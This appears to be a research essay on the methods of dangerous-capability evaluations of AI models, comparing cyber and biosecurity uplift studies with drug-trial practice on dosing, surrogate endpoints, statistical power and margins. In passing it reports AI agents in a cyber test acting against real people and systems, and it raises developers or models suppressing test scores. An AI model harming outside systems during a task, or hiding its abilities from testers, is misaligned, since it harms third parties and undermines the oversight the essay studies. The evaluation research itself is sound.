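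Developers have good reason to test above the expected level of effort, because they may misjudge their attackers and someone may discover a better technique after release. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind already do this when testing safeguards, giving the test attackers extra advantages because a real attacker might work much harder. The same reasoning applies to testing the model's abilities, at least when a mistake would be irreversible. Drug companies also often give volunteers more than the planned dose when they need to rule out a dangerous effect on heart rhythm.

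Excessive testing also has drawbacks. If a developer restricts a model because of what it can do only after a huge and unrealistic effort, the restriction hinders useful work for little gain in safety. The logarithmic curve also means that each further step of a cyber test takes more effort than the one before.

Irregular has proposed choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at very small budets because almost nothing works. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Its lowest point is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but can be a poor guide to what the model can do. In AISI's example, the model uses 40 million tokens per success at the small budget and about 167 million at the large one, so the small budget looks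 better on this measure. But an attacker who gets only one chance would pay for the large budget, because the model succeeds six times as often with it.

### Where the comparison with a drug fails

A drug's label fixes the dose, although patients sometimes take more. AI users, however, keep finding ways to get more from the same model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* proposes that testers be at least as capable as the users they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors could meet that standard for lone terrorists, but no team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on an open-weight model. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the post suggests repeating the tests as methods improve, so that the developer can respond if the results get worse. The developer of an open-weight model could also repeat the tests, but could do little about worse results.

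Lower prices also raise the dose an attacker can afford. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker could therefore buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good as Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did worse on the 32-step attack.

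Toxicity limits a drug's dose, but a larger budget does not harm a model, so the main limit on elicitation is cost. For a single cyberattack, that cost is low. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so fifty attempts would cost about $500, although testing many models on many tasks soon becomes expensive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50, but notes that the network had no security team and that a set-up error gave the model a head start.

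Elicitation can still harm other people. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A responsible tester may therefore have to use a lower dose than an attacker would, at least in the tools it gives the agents.

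The dose analogy also fits a model working alone better than a person using one. More tokens give a model more chances to correct itself. But novices in the Active Site trial who used the models more were not clearly more successful, and more conversation may not help someone who can't tell good advice from bad.

### Can one score at one budget rule anything out?

A high score at one budget is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only that the model didn't display it under those conditions. So AISI treats any score on a curve that is still rising as a lower bound. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which more computing power no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

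Even a flat curve isn't conclusive, because it may flatten for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. A model that refuses every question will score zero at any budget, and one without the right tools may get stuck at the same step each time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that weak gains are a property of the test protocol, and that other scaffolds or tools might produce larger ones.

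To rule out a capability, a developer would need to show that the model's score stays flat as the token budget grows, with refusals removed, a strong scaffold and repeated attempts, and after extra training if attackers could afford it. The conclusion would then hold for attackers with no more resources than the test assumed, until methods improve. A score of 5% at 2 million tokens is far from enough. If the model also scored 5% at 10 million and 50 million tokens under those conditions, the developer would have some evidence of a limit, provided it had made enough attempts to tell 5% from 15%.

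## Do proxy tasks work like surrogate endpoints?

A model's score measures its performance only on the task testers set, however hard they push the model. Testers have to use proxy tasks for biological and cyber attacks, so the developer also needs a reason to believe that success or failure on the proxy is informative about the real harm. Drug researchers need the same kind of reason before they rely on a surrogate endpoint.

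### How a surrogate can fail

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of drug trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Surrogates allow shorter, smaller trials, which give researchers less information about harms.

*Informed decision‐making* sets out the classic test of a surrogate, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether a drug changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. This requires the surrogate to predict the outcome and to capture the drug's whole effect on it. Once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure, for example, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change the doctor's estimate of stroke risk.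 If the drug also affects stroke risk in some other way, blood pressure does not capture its whole effect.

Relying on a surrogate endpoint failed badly for two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed the drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate endpoint.

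*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the episode was also a case of massive sponsorship bias, because the industry had a financial interest in the drugs. Doctors may since have applied the result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended it to people with other heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied. A surrogate can be valid for one group of patients or one kind of drug and misleading for another.

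### Showing danger and ruling it out

A sponsor usually uses a surrogate endpoint to show that a drug helps. A developer may use a proxy task either to show that a model is dangerous or to rule that out. Showing danger assumes that any model able to do the proxy task could also do the harmful one, while ruling it out assumes that any model able to do the harmful task could also do the proxy.

Suppose the harm is the theft of a company's customer records, and the proxy is finding an unknown flaw in the company's software. A model that finds a flaw may still be unable to steal the records if the company keeps them on a separate network and watches for intruders.

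Finding a software flaw isn't necessary for the theft either, because an attacker could instead trick an employee into giving away a password. A model that is poor at finding flaws may be very good at writing a message that does this, and a developer that tested only for software flaws would wrongly clear it. But a test showing that a model can carry out the whole theft by exploiting a flaw still demonstrates danger, even if other routes exist.

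| | Model passes the proxy | Model fails the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Success is sufficient for the harm | The model is dangerous | No conclusion |
| Success is necessary for the harm | No conclusion | The model can't do the harm, provided elicitation was good enough |

A second route also defeated the surrogate in CAST, since the drugs affected survival in some way other than by suppressing extra beats.

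Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the point about necessity in *Declare and Justify*, and want developers to state and defend that assumption whenever they use a test as evidence of safety. They think a developer might manage this for human misuse if its testers understand the possible routes to harm as well as an attacker would. They see no clear way to do it for an AI acting on its own, which might find a route no human had considered.

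*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If that is right, failure at an advanced laboratory task is weak evidence that someone could not cause harm in a simpler way.

A developer can test every route it knows of, or test a step that all of them share. Any theft of customer records ends with copying them out of the company, so a model that couldn't help with that step would be little use to the thief, whichever route the thief took. But the shared steps may be easy ones that capable models pass.

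In general, a task that is easier than causing the real harm is better for ruling out danger, and a harder task is better for showing it. If a model can't help someone in a well-stocked laboratory, it probably can't help the same person follow the same route in a garage. But if it can help in the laboratory, the person might still be unable to obtain the materials elsewhere.

### Large gains at a computer

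Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a science or engineering background, including graduates in English, film and sociology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Most of the models were from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

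Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the 4.16 is probably an odds ratio. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and their accuracy figures, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, give a plain ratio of roughly 3.5. The gain is large on either measure, although novices with AI still got about five answers in six wrong.

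Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI.

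This does not mean that AI made the novices as capable as experts, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same time, and perhaps let the experts use AI as well. The comparison between novices is more convincing, though the written results come from only ten people.

AI gave novices no measurable benefit on one long virology design task, where they averaged 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the key method, which may be why AI added so little. If so, much of its value elsewhere came from finding the right information. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and only about 15 people attempted the task.

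### Why the laboratory result was so different

The Active Site trial found no significant gain in the laboratory. Few participants finished, which explains some of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' result, but probably not all of it. In molecular cloning, where more people succeeded, the upper end of the interval for the risk ratio was 1.69, well below the gain Zhang and colleagues found at a computer.

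The computer tests may have overstated the danger. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in such tests, using the correct technical terms. The model therefore receives a problem that someone has already noticed and described properly. A novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it, and then judge whether the answer is right.

Novices are poor at that last step. When participants with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. The laboratory participants seem to have noticed the difficulty. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

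The laboratory results give less support than one might expect to the common view that the gap comes from tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained through experience. Cell culture depends heavily on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Cloning went much worse, although it required participants to analyse DNA sequences and choose among 17 DNA fragments, work that a model could in principle do for them.

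Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models often did this work badly. A good computer test could have detected this weakness. There was a hint of it in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, where models working alone scored only 49.2% on molecular biology. Someone who knew that score would have been less surprised by the cloning result than someone who knew only that AI made novices four times as accurate.

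Alternatively, the laboratory trial may have understated the danger, because a more skilled user might have noticed the bad advice. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices were not using all the help available.

Both explanations are probably correct. The ratio from the computer tests overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a novice in a laboratory, and the laboratory trial probably understates how much current models can help, because they give better advice than the mid-2025 models did.

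### Endpoints that require every step

Unlike a drug sponsor choosing a surrogate, an AI developer benefits from an endpoint that few people reach. Requiring success at every step of a long task can produce such an endpoint.

Suppose a task has three independent steps, and a model raises the success rate at each from 30% to 40%. The chance of completing all three is the product of the separate chances, so it rises from 2.7% (0.3³) to 6.4% (0.4³).

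| Steps required | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| 2 | 9% | 16% | 7 points | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.4% | 3.7 points | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8 points | 4.2 |

As the number of steps grows, the difference in success rates shrinks but their ratio increases. A developer that wanted the model to look harmless could report that it raised the success rate by less than four percentage points, while a critic could report that it more than doubled the number of people who finish. If 1,000 people made a serious attempt, the model would add 37 successes, which is a lot when each one could be a catastrophe.

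Counting only people who complete all three steps also discards information about partial progress. A study that did this would need about 490 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A study that compared the average number of steps completed would need about 120 in each group, with the same laboratory work.

A good argument for the stricter endpoint, completing the full task, is that an attacker needs a finished weapon and a partly finished one is useless. The best approach is to report results for both the full task and its separate steps, as Hong and colleagues did. SecureBio warns that a slightly wrong trial design may lead people to conclude that there is no risk when the correct reading is "this design can't see the risk."

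Multiplying the success rates for individual tasks can also understate how many people would complete all of them. In the Active Site trial, multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, and participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

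Repetition matters even more. If people in the invented example can try each step three times, and each try is independent, the chance of passing a step is 66% without the model and 78% with it. The model then raises the chance of completing all three steps by 20 percentage points, from 28% to 48%. A developer could therefore make the same model look much safer by allowing only one attempt, although a real attacker with enough materials could try again.

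### Discarding a proxy once a model passes it

A developer can also protect a reassuring conclusion by changing its opinion of a test. It can cite its models' failure on a set of virology questions as evidence of safety, then object when a later model passes that answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory.

This objection may be sound. If the knowledge in the questions is necessary for the harm but not sufficient, a model can pass the test without being dangerous, even though failing it would be reassuring. But a developer whose model passes has still lost its evidence of safety, and should treat the danger as possible until it has a new reason to believe the model is safe. Readers can check whether the developer relied on the test in this way by looking at what earlier system cards concluded from it.

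Replacing an easy test with a harder one is often necessary, but it can make progress difficult to see. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces a harder version of LAB-Bench, one of the question sets that Zhang and colleagues used. Models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and in some tasks they must find or read documents first. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the old version, depending on the model. Someone comparing last year's model on the old test with this year's model on the new one might think that AI had got worse at biology.

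*LABBench2* avoids this confusion by giving results for the same models on both versions. SecureBio recommends this kind of overlap because it lets testers follow a trend from one test to the next. A developer can't do this if it drops a test as soon as a model passes it and runs the replacement only on new models.

The proxy task also has to suit the conclusion drawn from it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several tests that OpenAI used in November 2026. In one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, it invents new methods for problems in computational biology. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory, and they could give early warning of a model that speeds up research in unexpected ways. A low score would be weak evidence that the model can't help with a known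 weapon, because someone copying existing work doesn't need to invent a method.

Turner also describes a Sequitur Research test in which the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms. This is closer to the practical work that question sets don't test, though only a comparison with a real laboratory could show how much closer.

### What would validate a proxy?

SecureBio's proposal for "correlates of uplift" would make that comparison systematic. Researchers would record how people used AI during a laboratory trial and identify where it helped or misled them. They would then find or write computer tests of the same abilities. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake in the laboratory and another did not, the test should show the same difference.

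Rodriguez and colleagues did part of this work with the Active Site transcripts. They have not shown that better advice leads to more success, and showing it would take another trial.

*Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* describes how researchers adapt Prentice's criteria to immune measurements. The table gives an equivalent for AI.

| For a vaccine | For an AI model |
|---|---|
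| Vaccinated people catch the disease less often | People with the model succeed in the laboratory more often |
| The vaccine raises the level of an antibody | Access to the model raises scores on a computer test |
| People with more of the antibody are better protected | People with higher scores succeed more often |
| Among people with the same antibody level, vaccination makes no further difference | Among people with the same score, access to the model makes no further difference |

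The Active Site trial can't meet even the first condition, because it found no significant difference in laboratory success. Researchers therefore need a trial with more successes before they can validate a proxy task this way.

They would also have to separate the participants' own ability from the model's help. In the internet group, participants who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with odds 1.95 times as high for a typical step up in score. They would probably do well on biology questions too. Scores on those questions could then predict who succeeds without predicting whether a better model helps.

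Cancer researchers have faced the same problem. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a surrogate often predicts which patients will do well but not which treatments will help. To check whether a surrogate predicts which treatments will help, researchers compare many trials and see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

For AI, that means comparing several models, from weak to strong. Researchers could randomly assign novices to one of these models or to the internet alone, give everyone the same laboratory tasks, and see whether the models with higher test scores produced more uplift. Older models would be useful, provided developers kept them available. The tasks would need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough for a fair number of people to succeed.

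Four models would be too few, because the correlation between score and uplift would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. With ten models, it would have to exceed 0.63. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, so ten separate trials of that size would cost about $19 million. A single trial with several groups could use one laboratory and one control group, but it would still need many more participants than Active Site had.

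The researchers should also choose the test questions before they see the laboratory results, and publish a prediction for the next model before anyone tries it. Otherwise they could try dozens of question sets until one happened to fit. They would then need to repeat the work with people who have some laboratory training, because a test that predicts how much a model helps novices may not predict how much it helps a graduate student.

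Even a well-validated test might not predict how useful a developer's newest model would be, because that model is usually more capable than any in the validation study. SecureBio notes that usefulness can jump suddenly once a model passes some unknown level of ability. The link between scores and usefulness could also weaken once scores had consequences, because developers would have a reason to suppress them. Keeping the questions private would make suppression harder, and an occasional new laboratory trial could reveal whether the link still held.

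## How large must a study be before finding nothing means anything?

A study can miss a real effect because it has too few participants, even with a well-chosen task and a fully elicited model. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a laboratory task with the internet alone, and a model raises that to 20%. A study needs about 199 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. With 25 in each group, the chance is about 17%, so about five in six such studies would report no significant uplift even though the model doubles the success rate.

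### Where the 199 comes from

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and the part in square brackets measures how much individual results vary. The two constants are numbers of standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, so that the measured difference falls below it by chance only 20% of the time. For success rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 196, and a slightly more exact version gives 199.

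The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small effects need very large studies.

| Success rate with the model (10% without it) | People per group for 80% power | Power with 25 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 686 | 8% |
| 20% | 199 | 17% |
| 30% | 62 | 45% |

The chances of detection in the last column would be lower with Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small groups. With 25 people per group, the test would detect the rise to 20% in only about 9% of studies.

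A study with 80% power misses one real effect in five. A drug company can tolerate that risk because overlooking a good drug mostly harms the company itself, but the harm from an overlooked danger falls on other people. Raising the power to 95% takes 329 people per group. At roughly $12,000 a participant, as in the Active Site trial, the 80% version would cost nearly $5 million and the 95% version about $8 million.

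### More runs or more tasks?

Tests of a model working alone are far cheaper to enlarge, but small ones can also miss a real capability. If a model fails all 20 of its runs at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Lowering this upper limit to 5% takes 59 consecutive failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

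Extra runs can't replace extra tasks, though. Suppose a developer wants to know a model's average success rate across a field such as virology. The true average is 50%, and the success rates for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.3 points |
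| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.6 points |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |

Forty runs on 40 tasks give a better estimate than a thousand runs on ten. With ten tasks, the error never falls below about 9.5 points, because extra runs can't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks.

Biological tests often have few tasks because experts need a long time to write and mark them. Claude Mythos 5 attempted two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic regarded any score above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where the earlier Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps in the marking scheme, rather than to reduced capability. That is plausible, but two tasks are too few to check it. Similarly, the OpenAI prediction test that Turner describes covers only the kinds of experiment that seven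 academics happened to run, however many times a model repeats it.

### Three small studies with people

In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a trial in which teams planned a biological attack. They randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and elsewhere, 2026) reports that the trial had 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64).

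Each team produced one plan, so the sample size was 15 however many people took part. Even if the teams had been split seven against eight, the trial would have needed a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations to reach 80% power. A difference that large would put the average team with a model ahead of about 93% of the teams without one. The trial is therefore some evidence against an enormous effect in 2023, but very little against a moderate one.

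OpenAI's 2024 study was much larger, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. None of the gains was significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests.

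Researchers correct for multiple comparisons because someone who tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. With the correction, each outcome must be significant at the 0.5% level. In a drug trial, this stops a sponsor from advertising the one outcome in ten that looked good by luck. But an effect that a single test would detect 80% of the time would be detected only 50% of the time at the stricter level. In a test for danger, that helps a developer who hopes to find nothing. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued that OpenAI should not have applied the correction and that the results were more worrying than the company suggested.

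Correcting for multiple tests is reasonable when claiming that GPT-4 improved a particular outcome, but it does nothing to show that GPT-4 is safe. Applied consistently, the correction also widens the confidence intervals, so a company that corrects more strictly has to admit that a larger uplift is possible. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by naming one main outcome in advance, as Active Site later did.

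The third study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, each participant tried to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and make them produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try again.

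| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first row looks like a threefold gain, but its p-value is about 0.52. With five people in each group, a difference is significant only if one group has at least four more successes than the other. An expert also helped participants who were stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's effect.

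### The case for description over power

Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot was too small to reach statistical significance, but argue that significance shouldn't be the aim. Under the heading "Description over power", they say that a formal test of uplift doesn't make sense because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record what participants do at each step and which mistakes they make. They also say that regulators and designers don't currently use these studies for "go/no-go" decisions, so nobody needs a single unambiguous answer.

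The team's own observations show how useful description can be. While the team was developing the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. One or two cases are enough to show that a model can make this mistake. The team also saw a possible safeguard in it, since a developer could have its models refuse to give detailed instructions for common laboratory equipment. The later analysis of the Active Site transcripts was also useful because it traced many failures to the models' bad advice.

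The argument from variation is weaker, because variation is a reason to recruit more people. Patients vary too, which is why drug trials assign large numbers of them at random. If people differ greatly in aptitude, a study of ten can easily put the two most able participants in the same group, and researchers can't tell from careful notes what the result would have been had those two been split up.

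Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and their safety policies tie safeguards to the results of capability assessments. For that decision they need a rough estimate of how much the model helps, which a description of how it helps doesn't provide.

The team's rule of thumb for sample size also resembles a power calculation. The team suggests a treatment group about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up each time, that means at least 100 people. The rule makes some sense because such an attacker would eventually succeed about half the time even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success. But at that success rate, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one success, and raising that chance to 95% would take 299 people. By the same rule, a group of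 five suits an attacker with a 20% chance of giving up after each failure.

Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that a larger study is better, other things being equal. They recommend one or more large experiments, perhaps run by a consortium. Researchers could use the results to build computer tests to repeat on each new model. Their argument is therefore best read as supporting close observation within a large study, and small pilots to prepare for one.

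### One data set under two rules

Suppose three of 25 people (12%) succeed without a model and four of 25 (16%) succeed with it. The p-value is about 0.7, so a developer that releases models unless a study finds significant uplift would release this one.

A second developer has decided in advance to tolerate a rise of at most 10 percentage points, and it releases a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that limit. Here the interval runs from 15 points in favour of the internet to 23 points in favour of the model, so the study hasn't ruled out a rise above 10 points and the developer can't release the model. If the percentages stayed the same, the study would need about 260 people in each group to bring the whole interval below the limit.

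The next table shows how often a harmless model and a dangerous one would pass each rule if 10% of the control group succeed. The harmless model doesn't change the success rate, and the dangerous one raises it by exactly 10 percentage points.

| People per group | Model | Passes if uplift is not significant | Passes if the interval is below 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Harmless | 98% | About 20% |
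| 25 | Dangerous | 83% | About 3% |
| 199 | Harmless | 98% | 91% |
| 199 | Dangerous | 20% | About 3% |

When a study is small, the significance rule clears almost every model, which is one reason a developer may prefer small studies. The margin rule clears almost none, even if they are harmless. A larger sample means fewer missed dangers under the significance rule and fewer needless restrictions under the margin rule.

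The margin rule is sometimes the more lenient one. With 5,000 people in each group, success rates of 10% and 12% would differ significantly, but the confidence interval for the difference would run only from about 1 to 3 percentage points. The first developer would have to hold back a model that the second could release.

### Margins in drug trials and in AI

The second developer's rule comes from non-inferiority trials, which can lead to biocreep. Suppose an established pill prevents four strokes per hundred patients compared with a placebo. A company testing a gentler alternative might set a margin of two, so the trial would succeed if the interval excluded more than two extra strokes per hundred patients compared with the established pill. The margin has to be smaller than the established pill's own benefit, since otherwise a useless drug could pass. Below that limit, choosing the margin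 is a medical judgement about how much benefit patients should give up for fewer side effects or a lower price.

An AI developer would have to base its margin on how much harm a rise would cause. For a real attack, a 10-point rise would mean 100 more successes in every 1,000 serious attempts, far more than anyone would accept. But ruling out even one extra success in 1,000 attempts would take about 1.4 million people per group, so no trial can do it directly. To make a trial feasible, the developer has to set the margin on an easier proxy task, then argue separately that a 10-point rise on the proxy means a much smaller rise in successful attacks.

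A large sample and a fixed margin aren't enough to make a finding of no difference meaningful. If the patients in a non-inferiority trial forget to take their pills, both groups will do equally badly and the new drug will appear to match the old one. Such a trial lacks **assay sensitivity**, which ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups in drug trials, defines as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial demonstrates this ability when it finds a benefit, but not when it finds no difference, and sloppy work makes a finding of no difference more likely.

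The guideline lets researchers rely on earlier trials if those trials reliably found the established drug's benefit under similar conditions. This is difficult in depression, where many trials have failed to distinguish effective drugs from a placebo. A stronger method is to add a third group whose result researchers can predict. In studies of whether a new drug disturbs the heart's rhythm, some volunteers take a positive control, the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is known to prolong part of the heartbeat slightly. If the study can't detect the antibiotic's effect, finding no effect from the new drug isn't evidence that it has none.

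In an AI uplift study, the positive control could be a group given help that is known to work, such as an experienced biologist on call or a tested protocol. If Active Site had included such a group and only 5% of its members had finished, that would have suggested that eight weeks was too short for novices whatever help they had, and the null result for AI would have meant very little. If 50% had finished, the AI group's 5.2% would have been much more reassuring. Romero-Severson and colleagues had a technician check that their task worked with the materials supplied. This sensible precaution showed that a trained person could do the task, but not whether good advice would help a novice.

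Detecting a positive control with a large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 50%, takes only about 20 people per group. However, a study that can detect a 40-point rise may still miss a 10-point one, so the ideal control has an effect close to the margin. Moxifloxacin is attractive partly because its effect on the heartbeat is small. An older model with a modest uplift might serve the same purpose, but researchers would first need a large trial to measure that uplift.

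For tests without human participants, developers could check the tests on a model with a deliberately hidden ability. If the testers can't recover an ability they know is there, their failure to find one in a new model isn't informative.

### Amazon's three conditions

The largest of these studies, which Gupta and colleagues ran on an unreleased model for Amazon, had 527 participants with little or no training in the relevant science. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Four to six experts rated each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

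In each of the four fields, one group of about 45 people planned with the internet and a second planned with the model. A third group spent a day planning with the internet and a second day revising the same plans with the model. This let Amazon measure how much the model helped people create a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one.

To count as "material uplift", a gain on at least one of the experts' measures had to meet three conditions.

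| Condition | Effect on false alarms | Effect on missed dangers | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction | Removes most lucky results among many measures | More real gains fall short | Allows for multiple comparisons |
| A rise of at least 10% of the measure's scale | Excludes gains too small to matter | Misses small gains, and about half of those exactly at the limit | The gain should be substantive |
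| Both of the above when creating plans and when revising them | Luck has to strike twice | Misses a model that helps with only one | More confidence that the gain isn't noise |

Correcting for multiple comparisons and requiring a gain in both creating and revising plans can together make a real gain much harder to detect. Suppose a single uncorrected test would detect a real gain on one measure 80% of the time. If the correction covers 30 comparisons, a number chosen for illustration, the chance of detection falls to about 37%. If the gain is equally detectable in creating and revising plans, and the two results are independent, both tests will detect it only 13% of the time. For a useless model, the chance of a false alarm on at least one of 30 independent measures falls from 53% to 2.5% with the correction, and to almost nothing when both tests must also show a gain.

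Amazon's actual rule was probably less extreme than this, because experts' ratings of one plan tend to rise and fall together and the third group's first-day plans served as controls in both comparisons. A model that improved plans on every measure would also have many chances to trigger the rule. Even so, each condition makes the rule more likely to miss a danger.

The minimum size was also a problem in biology. For plans created with the model, the technical experts put the average probability of successfully delivering the weapon at 7% and of mass casualties at 2.6%. To count as material, a rise had to be at least 10% of the scale, or 10 percentage points on these measures, so neither could have reached it even if the control group had scored zero. A rise in the probability of mass casualties from 0.5% to 2.6% would have made them about five times as likely but would not have counted as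 material. Other measures, such as technical accuracy, had more room to rise.

Requiring a gain in both kinds of planning also fits poorly with the results. Gupta and colleagues found that the two could change significantly in opposite directions, and concluded that creating and revising plans are different abilities. If so, a gain in either could be dangerous alone, because an attacker who already has a plan needs help only with revising it. In the chemical field, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but this did not count as material uplift.

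The double requirement has a better justification than the one in the paper. Participants who revised their plans had four extra hours and a second look at their work, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The comparison of plans written from scratch doesn't have this flaw, so requiring a gain there too prevents Amazon from crediting the model with the benefit of extra time. Giving some of the control group a second internet-only day would have solved the problem without hiding real gains.

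Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon responded with extra training and content filters, and reports that the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The radiological result is some evidence of assay sensitivity, since the study detected uplift in at least one field. It is weaker evidence that the study could have detected uplift in biology, where the tasks, participants and technical experts were different.

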